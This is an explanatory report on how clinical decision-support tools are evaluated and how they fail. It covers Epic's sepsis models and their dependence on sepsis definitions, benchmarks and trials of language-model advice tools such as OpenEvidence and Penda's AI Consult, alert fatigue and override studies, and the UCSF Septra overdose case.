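The reported figures overstate how well the model would perform in a hospital because they exclude some cases from the first hour. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from that hour until complete blood count results are available, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the rest, so the model would have given a usable early warning for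 at most about 42% of all cases there. At Emory, the maximum is about 54%. How quickly a hospital can draw and analyze blood therefore affects how many patients the model can help.

False alarms remained common. If every score above the threshold produced an alert, staff would see 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Most alerts would come soon after patients arrived. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce their number, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate. The measured AUROC also depends on whether researchers evaluate patients or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each patient is judged once and 0.62 when every prediction is judged.

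### Whether the second model still follows clinicians

The second model seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site.

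The results from Mass General Brigham are less clear. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not get significantly worse when they used only predictions from before clinicians recognized sepsis. They saw no decline when they removed scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first lactate test. A measure of precision improved at the same time, so the restriction may also have changed the mix of patients.

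The Sepsis-3 label has a timing problem of its own. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centers written descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could therefore predict the label a few hours in advance and still alert after clinicians would have started treatment. The study covers only eight cases and probably exaggerates the delay, since clinicians reading a case description may think of sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. But it shows that replacing billing codes with a published definition does not guarantee that a model predicts when a patient needs treatment.

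Alerts can also affect the label. An alert may prompt a physician to order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders help the patient qualify as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. All four health systems in the 2026 study were showing clinicians the alerts during data collection. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same as before, which suggests the effect was small. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians during its test.

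### How the definition of sepsis changes the results

Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis, each designed for a different purpose and applied by computer to the same 198,494 encounters. Researchers commonly use Sepsis-3. SEP-1 is the basis for federal reporting on hospital quality, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis across the population.

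| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Typical warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The positive predictive values and warning times are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3, partly because fewer than half as many patients meet the SEP-1 definition of sepsis. Depending on the definition used, a vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model in the same hospitals.

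The choice of definition also determines which alerts count as errors. A patient may meet Sepsis-3 but not the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which requires a longer course of antibiotics, so an alert for this patient is correct under Sepsis-3 and false under the other definition. People who measure a model's accuracy must first agree on a definition of sepsis, which experts still dispute. The amiodarone reminder didn't raise this problem, because nobody had to debate whether a patient had taken the drug for a year.

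### Comparisons with the checklist and effects on patients

A more accurate model may still warn clinicians later than a checklist. At five hospitals in one US health system in 2019 and 2020, Epic's first model at a threshold of 8 classified admissions better than the SIRS checklist, and the average of the model's sensitivity and specificity was 79%. The comparison of alert times started shortly before clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics. From that point, patients typically took 7 minutes to meet the SIRS criteria and 68 minutes to reach the model's threshold. The less accurate checklist could therefore have been more useful to a hospital that wanted to start treatment sooner. Wong and colleagues consider Epic's second model more accurate than SIRS, but they did not run both on the same patients.

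Whether alerts help patients depends on how clinicians respond to them as well as on the alerts' accuracy. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alert systems. The figure covers alert systems as a group, so it doesn't show that learned models help more than checklists.

Some learned models have promising results. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which a team at Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and physicians, was trained on five years of patient records. It accounts for other illnesses that resemble sepsis and, at clinicians' request, alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction. Across five hospitals it detected 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded a judgment on 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, well above the positive predictive values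 of Epic's models. These figures are not fully comparable, however, because the TREWS figure is based on clinicians' judgments and the Epic figures on a computer definition of sepsis.

The main study of TREWS and patient outcomes included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones rather than hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may also have responded faster on quieter shifts or to more obvious cases, and the adjustment may not have removed such differences. The result is good evidence that faster responses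 are associated with better survival, but weaker evidence that TREWS improved survival.

COMPOSER, a neural network model from the University of California San Diego, can classify a case as "indeterminate" when a patient is too different from those in its training data. Its developers previously reported that this reduced false alarms by 75%. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments before and after the hospital group switched COMPOSER on. The alerts went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month. Nurses most often responded that they would notify a physician immediately, and patients whose nurses chose this response received antibiotics sooner.

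During the five months with COMPOSER, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in the hospital. The researchers estimate that 11.4% would have died without it, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths. But mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The decline was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study had no comparison group from the same period and did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

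Randomized trials provide stronger evidence, but few exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one at a hospital in Thailand, where 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% with usual care. This result shows that patients were treated faster, but not that more of them survived.

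Even Epic's first model may have helped some patients. After the 2024 Michigan study, the company told Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had published positive results with the same model in different workflows. Boussina and colleagues mention a small single-center randomized trial in which patients in the Epic score group spent more days alive and out of the hospital. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, but they warn that it relied on billing codes and may have included more mild cases after the alert began. These results are compatible with the poor accuracy at Michigan, because an alert that is often wrong can still help if it works better in a particular emergency department and staff can quickly rule out false alarms.

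### Why one case can't reveal a statistical error

One test patient could prove that the amiodarone reminder was broken. But even a good sepsis model misses some cases and raises many false alarms, so no single patient could have proved that Epic's first model performed poorly. The researchers in Michigan had to count its errors across tens of thousands of hospitalizations to find out.

Such a count requires many cases, as the second model's results at Michigan show. In 1,000 encounters with 41 cases of sepsis, a model with a sensitivity of 60% misses about 16. If its sensitivity fell to 50%, it would miss 20 or 21, but chance alone often changes the number by three or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting this decline, the hospital would need about 190 sepsis cases, or around 4,600 encounters. Michigan sees that many encounters in less than three weeks. A hospital with 20 encounters a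 day and the same rate of sepsis would need more than seven months, and during that time the model would miss half of the sepsis cases instead of 40%.

Finding a poor rate also doesn't show what caused it. Low sensitivity for sepsis could come from the training label, a threshold copied from another hospital, slow blood tests or a change in the kinds of patients who arrive, and each has a different remedy. An analyst has to compare groups of patients to tell these causes apart, which requires still more cases.

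Some errors go undetected even in a large sample. The sepsis definitions in these studies all rely at least partly on tests, treatments or diagnoses that clinicians recorded, so a low score can count as correct when clinicians also missed the patient's sepsis. To find these cases, physicians would have to review the charts of patients whom neither the model nor the treating clinicians had identified as having sepsis.

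## How recommendations written by language models fail

A sepsis score is a single number that researchers can compare with what later happened to the patient. A language model's answer may contain ten recommendations, and a reader has to judge each one and think of any that are missing. Millions of these answers now reach clinicians every month, many through apps that hospitals don't control.

### Which tools clinicians use

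The best data on use come from OpenEvidence, a free, advertising-funded service for clinicians. Its software searches medical articles and guidelines, then passes what it finds to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used the AI service OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and users asked roughly 270 million questions in that time. A third of the questions were about treatment and 14% about diagnosis, according to a French-language article on the same study, *OpenEvidence* (2026). Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of physicians' questions fell outside their own field, where they are less able to recognize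 a wrong answer. Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the study, which measured use, not accuracy or effects on patients.

OpenEvidence has several competitors. Doximity, a professional network for physicians, offers an assistant called Ask. Phull (2026) reports in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that more than 150 health systems have deployed Doximity's AI tools. OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians that is free to verified US medical professionals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026).

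These tools are also moving into the health record. The research firm Sacra reports that Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, announced plans in February 2026 to put OpenEvidence into its Epic software, and that Mount Sinai in New York then deployed it across the organization. In August, AJMC (2026) reported a similar agreement with OneOncology, which works with cancer practices. The location matters for oversight because a hospital can keep a copy of advice that appears in its own record software, but usually has neither the question nor the answer when a physician uses a phone app.

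### Why an alert count reveals so little

Suppose a 30-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with pain in her lower right abdomen. She may have appendicitis or an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. A simple rule could remind the physician to order a pregnancy test for any woman of childbearing age who has abdominal pain and no recent test result. If these reminders suddenly stopped, a graph of alert counts would show the drop.

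If the hospital replaced the rule with a language model that comments on the physician's notes, the model might write any of four comments for this patient.

| Comment | Problem | Alerts counted |
|---|---|---|
| Consider appendicitis. Order a pregnancy test, a blood count and an ultrasound. | None | 1 |
| Consider appendicitis. Order a blood count and an ultrasound. | Omits the pregnancy test | 1 |
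| Probably a stomach infection. Prescribe antibiotics and send the patient home. | Recommends a dangerous action | 1 |
| Wait a day before ordering any tests, as a recent trial supports. | Cites a trial that excluded women who might be pregnant | 1 |

The hospital's graph shows one alert for the safe comment and one for each of the three dangerous ones, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart. It would still show a complete outage.

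Sorting comments by color, as Penda Health's AI Consult does, doesn't reveal when the model has missed a problem. A model that fails to detect a missing pregnancy test may return the same green checkmark it gives when care needs no change. Changes in the rate of red alerts are also ambiguous. During a study at Penda, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues attribute the decline to clinicians learning to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts, but a model that had become more lenient could have produced the same decline.

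AI Consult has no score or threshold to audit, so someone has to read its alerts to judge their quality. In a randomized trial of the tool, Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of family physicians read 1,000 outputs with red alerts. The panel judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These figures cover only red alerts, so they don't measure how often the tool showed a green checkmark despite a serious problem.

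### Omissions and wrong actions

A physician who reads the third comment in the table can object to the antibiotics. The error in the second comment is an omission, so it is as easy to overlook as a missing reminder. Omissions also seem to be the more common kind of serious error.

The main evidence is the NOHARM benchmark, which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced in *First, do NOHARM* and revised in July 2026. They started with 100 real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to protect the patients. For these cases they compiled 4,249 actions that a physician might plausibly take. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a wrong action. An error counts as severe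 only if all three physicians rated it severe. Language models compare each answer with the list of actions. Their gradings agreed with physicians' about as closely as physicians' agreed with one another's.

One study examined 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

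Language models can still recommend dangerous actions. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

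The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. In *Independent benchmark* (2026), AMBOSS advertises that its tool, LiSA, had the lowest rate, at 2.9%, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four. According to Phull, the general models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Both have since had successors.

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a smaller benchmark of diagnostic safety with 900 cases, includes some newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, Claude Fable 5.1 71.1, GPT-6.1 Sol 69.2 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8, which is too close to tell whether the first is better than the others. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, scored −116.6, lower than escalating every patient would score. These points are not percentages of cases, so they don't show whether the newer models would make fewer severe errors on NOHARM. Answer keys are also hard to write,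 and Cortico replaced its earlier labels after they disagreed with a reference standard in 37 of 142 cases.

High scores on medical exams are limited evidence of safety. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an OpenEvidence model called Darwin got every question right on MedQA, a set of exam questions. But MedQA is multiple choice, so the right answer is always among the options. It can't test whether a model would think of ordering a pregnancy test, for example, without seeing it listed.

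NOHARM probably overstates some omissions. Its strict grading can count an action as missing when an answer implies it but doesn't spell it out. Many omissions concerned counseling or follow-up, and a physician would supply some of the missing steps anyway. Trivial gaps are less likely to count as severe because three physicians must agree. The rates apply to difficult outpatient questions, so they are not estimates of how often patients come to harm.

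### Variable answers

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of likely candidates. Because the choice is partly random, the woman with abdominal pain could get the first comment in the table on Monday and the second on Tuesday. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely candidate. Lower temperatures make answers more consistent, and Penda's trial used 0.1, close to the minimum of zero.

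A low temperature doesn't help when two clinicians describe the same patient differently. To test the effect of such differences, Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each NOHARM case by changing details, such as the patient's medical history, in ways that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, though performance dropped less for the clinical tools than for the general models. A hospital that tests a tool on one description of each patient will therefore tend to overestimate how well it handles real notes.

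### Citations that don't support the advice

A reviewer can check a rule's citation once, but a language model may cite different articles in every answer, so someone has to check the citations each time. The cited article may not contain the claim, or it may concern patients unlike the one being treated. An editorial published with the study of OpenEvidence users warned that a reference does not guarantee correct interpretation or application to the patient.

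In July 2026 OpenEvidence introduced a feature that rates the quality of medical literature with GRADE, a standard framework for judging evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The ratings help physicians distinguish a large trial from a weak study, but the trial in the fourth comment could earn a high grade and still be irrelevant to a woman who might be pregnant. Doximity addresses this problem more directly by having physicians compare AI answers with the cited sources. NOHARM didn't test citations, so its error rates don't include this kind of failure.

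### Changes to the model

A vendor can replace the language model behind a tool without changing what users see on the screen. OpenEvidence announced three new models in September 2026, but a tool's answers can also change without an announcement. Doximity refreshes its index of publications daily and uses physicians' corrections to improve later answers. Someone who asks the same question twice, a month apart, may in effect be using two different tools.

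Test results are hard to interpret when a product may have changed between tests. Wu and colleagues tested some products by hand in April and May 2026 and through an automated connection in May and June. Wherever both scores were available, the manual one was lower, and the researchers can't rule out that the products changed in between. One company said it was updating its system and asked for a repeat test. Repeat tests are also controversial. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) quotes OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, who objected to them when disputing Doximity's score.

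Researchers can keep a model from changing during a study by fixing its version. Penda's trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o throughout, and the researchers describe their results as a benchmark for that time, not a lasting estimate of what such tools can do. A hospital that buys a finished product may not be able to fix the version, and its own evaluation goes out of date when the vendor changes the model, the prompt or the search index.

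### Results from Penda's clinics

Three studies at Penda measured what happened when a language model advised clinicians about real patients. All used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

The earliest data come from July to September 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to get advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits. About 99% of the answers agreed with local guidelines, and 3.4% contained invented or inaccurate information. In one, the model read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 37 of these raised major concerns. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

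Clinicians fully or partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations, but only 22% of the beneficial ones. This comparison may make human review look worse than it was. When the researchers re-examined the cases with major concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by changing nothing, while beneficial advice usually required a change of plan.

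Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Independent physicians read the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

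The randomized trial then ran from April to July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers, the clinicians who provide most primary care in Kenya, to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

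The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial makes a large effect in either direction unlikely but does not establish whether there is a small benefit. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

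### Whether the tools prevent more errors than they cause

Supporters of these tools argue that critics compare them with perfect care instead of the care patients get. At Penda, reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of clinicians' initial notes, and 9% of all the notes posed a severe or life-threatening risk. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who found an infant's heart defect after AI Consult checked her work. She said that otherwise the child "would have just gone home".

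Wu and colleagues make a similar point with a hypothetical physician who does nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases, more than any model they tested. This is a weak comparison because few physicians would do nothing. In their randomized study, which offers a fairer one, 101 physicians each worked through six written cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Physicians wrote better plans with access to AI but still did worse than many AI systems alone. They often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have produced better results than either the physicians or the model achieved.

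The opposing argument is that an average can improve while rare, severe errors go unmeasured. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy is not enough, and that safety depends on the frequency, severity and type of harmful errors. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who co-chairs Doximity's review program, told Lazarus that omissions need to come "as close to zero as possible".

The Penda trial shows how hard such errors are to measure. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, too few to reveal a modest difference. The researchers report that detecting such a difference would take more than 100,000 patients. If the tool caused a severe injury in one of every 10,000 visits, there would be a 63% chance that none of the 4,693 patients analyzed in the AI group had one. Clinicians asked OpenEvidence about 30 million questions in May 2026, according to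 company figures in a New York Times article that Currier (2026) quotes. One severe injury per 10,000 questions would mean about 3,000 injuries that month.

The two positions are compatible, because a tool can prevent many ordinary errors and still cause a few severe ones that clinicians would not have made on their own. There is fairly good evidence that language models improve written notes and plans, but only weak evidence so far that they improve patients' health. Neither the trial nor the benchmark can rule out rare severe harm.

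### Why fewer errors can be harder to catch

Physicians learn to check a tool whose advice is often wrong. A physician who has read 200 good answers in a row has less reason to spend five minutes checking the next one, and less practice at finding mistakes. The remaining errors may also be harder to see, because better models are less likely to recommend something absurd, and an answer looks complete even when a test is missing.

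A more accurate model may not make patients safer if physicians trust it more and check its advice less carefully. In NOHARM, the worst model made severe errors in 24.6% of cases and the best tool in 2.9%. If physicians caught 90% of the worst model's severe errors but only 15% of the best tool's, errors would get past them in about 2.5% of cases with either one. A smaller decline in vigilance would leave some of the benefit intact. NOHARM didn't measure these catch rates, but researchers can estimate them by planting errors in the advice that physicians receive.

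Another model can do some of the checking, and it doesn't check less carefully after seeing 200 good answers. Wu and colleagues had models review either their own answers or those of other companies' models. Reviewing another company's model worked better, probably because the two made partly different mistakes. But the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations did worse than a single model. The second model can also overlook the same test as the first, and a physician who sees that the two agree may be even less inclined to look for it.

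## Alert fatigue: why clinicians dismiss warnings

Clinicians tend to click away older kinds of alerts. AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, attributes this alert fatigue to the number of alerts and the fact that most of them are irrelevant. With a language model, physicians may instead check the output less carefully because it is usually right.

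Alert overload and distrust need different remedies. Overloaded physicians get more alerts than they have time to read and will miss important ones even when every alert is useful, so the hospital should show fewer. Physicians who distrust an alert have learned that it is usually wrong and ignore it even on a quiet day, so the hospital should make it more accurate. A clinician at a children's hospital described distrust in KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders*: "if you see enough nonsense, you're going to start ignoring it."

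Both causes may have contributed to a near miss at that hospital. Doctors overlooked information about how a patient might react to a drug because it appeared among many warnings about minor risks. The drug caused a potentially lethal reaction, but the hospital caught the mistake in time. Clinicians can also distrust alerts without being fatigued by them. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that staff didn't rely on the alerts in their record software because the alerts weren't effective, "so there's no fatigue involved".

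### How often clinicians are right to override an alert

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it without doing what it advises. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then checked overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines. They might judge an override appropriate if, for example, the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction.

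| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

An override rate means little on its own. If clinicians override 90% of allergy alerts, the alerts are probably at fault, but the same rate for kidney alerts may mean patients are getting the wrong dose. The ranges are wide partly because each study wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override, so differences in how careful physicians are don't fully explain them.

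In one intensive care study in the review, reviewers found actual or potential harm from the drug in 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

Newer studies suggest that clinicians often consider the patient before they override an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, but 60% when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before and 4% when the patient had not. Past use is sensible to consider, although it doesn't prove that the drug is safe for the patient.

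Some overrides are postponements. According to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of these cases, the reason they chose was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A hospital that counts all 742 as rejections will underestimate the alert's usefulness, although the count doesn't show how often clinicians carried out those plans.

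### What makes clinicians accept fewer alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested possible causes using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

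Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept about 14%. The researchers did not find lower acceptance among clinicians with more patients and visits, so general busyness probably doesn't explain why clinicians overrode reminders.

About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders repeated one from the same year about the same patient. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in this share. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the original reminder and 52% when they had accepted it.

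Ancker and colleagues also examined whether clinicians respond less to a reminder as it becomes familiar. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out an effect of familiarity. The researchers cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

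These results support the overload explanation in a narrow form, in which clinicians struggle with too many messages about one patient rather than too many patients. They are also compatible with distrust. The study covered more than a million reminders, too many to read and judge for relevance, so it used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. Clinicians may have ignored repeats because the repeats made the list longer or because they had learned that repeats contained nothing new. The study compared clinicians without changing what they saw, so other differences between them could also explain part of the result.

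*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer of these alerts overrode 70% of them on average, while the 40 prescribers who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate, which means many of the overrides were probably mistakes.

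A small study cited by Ancker and colleagues bears more directly on whether trivial alerts lead clinicians to miss serious ones. Experts identified inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts shown at the same time.

Many hospitals therefore remove alerts of little value. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital that surveyed its physicians and removed two types, one of which only flagged a drug as powerful. But a lower override rate after such a change doesn't prove that clinicians are paying more attention. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes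 50 that they always override. They will now override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, even if they read no more carefully than before.

### The overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he took about 39 pills of Septra, a common antibiotic, instead of the one he was supposed to take. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician who later built a book around the case, said in an interview, *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (UCSF, 2015), that the hospital had the best computer system money could buy.

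The intended dose was 160 milligrams, the amount in one pill. But according to EyeWorld (2017), the software defaulted to milligrams per kilogram of body weight for children under 40 kilograms, so the order became 160 milligrams per kilogram. For a patient of about 38.5 kilograms, this comes to 6,160 milligrams, or 38.5 pills.

The software warned about the dose. The admitting physician, who had dozens of unfinished tasks, assumed the alert was another irrelevant one and dismissed it. The pharmacist who processed the order also ignored the alerts. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports that the system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy. A warning about 39 times the right dose could therefore look much like a warning about a slightly high one.

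A robot then dispensed the pills. A person counting out 39 pills for one patient might have asked why.

The last check was at the bedside. The nurse had given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a vein. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), she thought 39 pills seemed like a lot and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill instead, and the software showed 39 as the intended dose. The scan compared the pills with the order, so it could catch the wrong drug but not an error in the order.

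The boy swallowed all the pills. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so severe that he felt "numb all over". He later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

The physician and pharmacist took the software's warnings too lightly, and the nurse relied too heavily on its confirmation. The software had already flagged the dose more than once, so more alerts would probably not have helped. A better remedy is to make alerts for dangerous errors look different from alerts for trivial ones. Poly and colleagues recommend grading interaction alerts by severity, so that clinicians can't simply click past the most dangerous ones. A similar rule for doses could have stopped this order.

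### Why a learned model can still produce many false alarms

A learned model could reduce distrust if it used more information about the patient and raised fewer false alarms. Sepsis models have not solved this problem so far. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model on 31,951 emergency visits and hospital stays at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, between August and October 2024. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 (3.3%). Clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers used the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

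The researchers counted false alarms in two ways. The first, by patient, counts each hospitalization once. A patient with sepsis counts as correctly flagged if the score reached 25 in the eight hours before sepsis began, and a patient without sepsis counts as a false alarm if the score ever reached 25. By this count, the model falsely flagged six patients for every one it flagged correctly.

The second method counts predictions. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. This method produced about 24 false alerts for every true one. A patient whose score stays high for ten hours without sepsis counts as one false alert under the first method and about ten under the second.

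The second count also includes false alarms that the first leaves out. If a patient's score is high on Monday morning and sepsis begins on Wednesday, the count by patient leaves out Monday's alert, though a physician would still have had to deal with it. If a hospital showed one alert each time the score crossed the threshold, it would have fewer than 24 pop-ups per true one, because a score that stayed high would not set off a new alert every hour. Even so, Tuttle and colleagues expect this many false alerts to be unsustainable in practice.

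These results come from a preprint, and the hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients. Retraining would probably help. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study in which a locally trained version had an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions, compared with 0.62 at Tufts. They warn that the two results are not directly comparable.

False alarms from a sepsis model also take longer to rule out than many irrelevant drug alerts. A physician who knows that a patient has taken a drug safely for years can dismiss an allergy alert in a few seconds. Ruling out sepsis may require examining the patient, so physicians are probably more tempted to assume that a sepsis alert is false.

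### How muting can hide a true alert

To limit interruptions, many hospitals mute an alert for a while after it appears. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by silencing all alerts about a patient for eight hours after each one. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

An invented patient shows how this can happen.

| Time | Patient | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Pain and a fast heartbeat raise the score to 27 | Alert; the physician finds no infection and dismisses it |
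| 13:00 | Blood pressure falls and the score rises to 45 | No alert, because of the mute |
| 17:00 | The score is still 45 | The mute ends and a second alert appears |
| 18:00 | The patient meets the definition of sepsis | |

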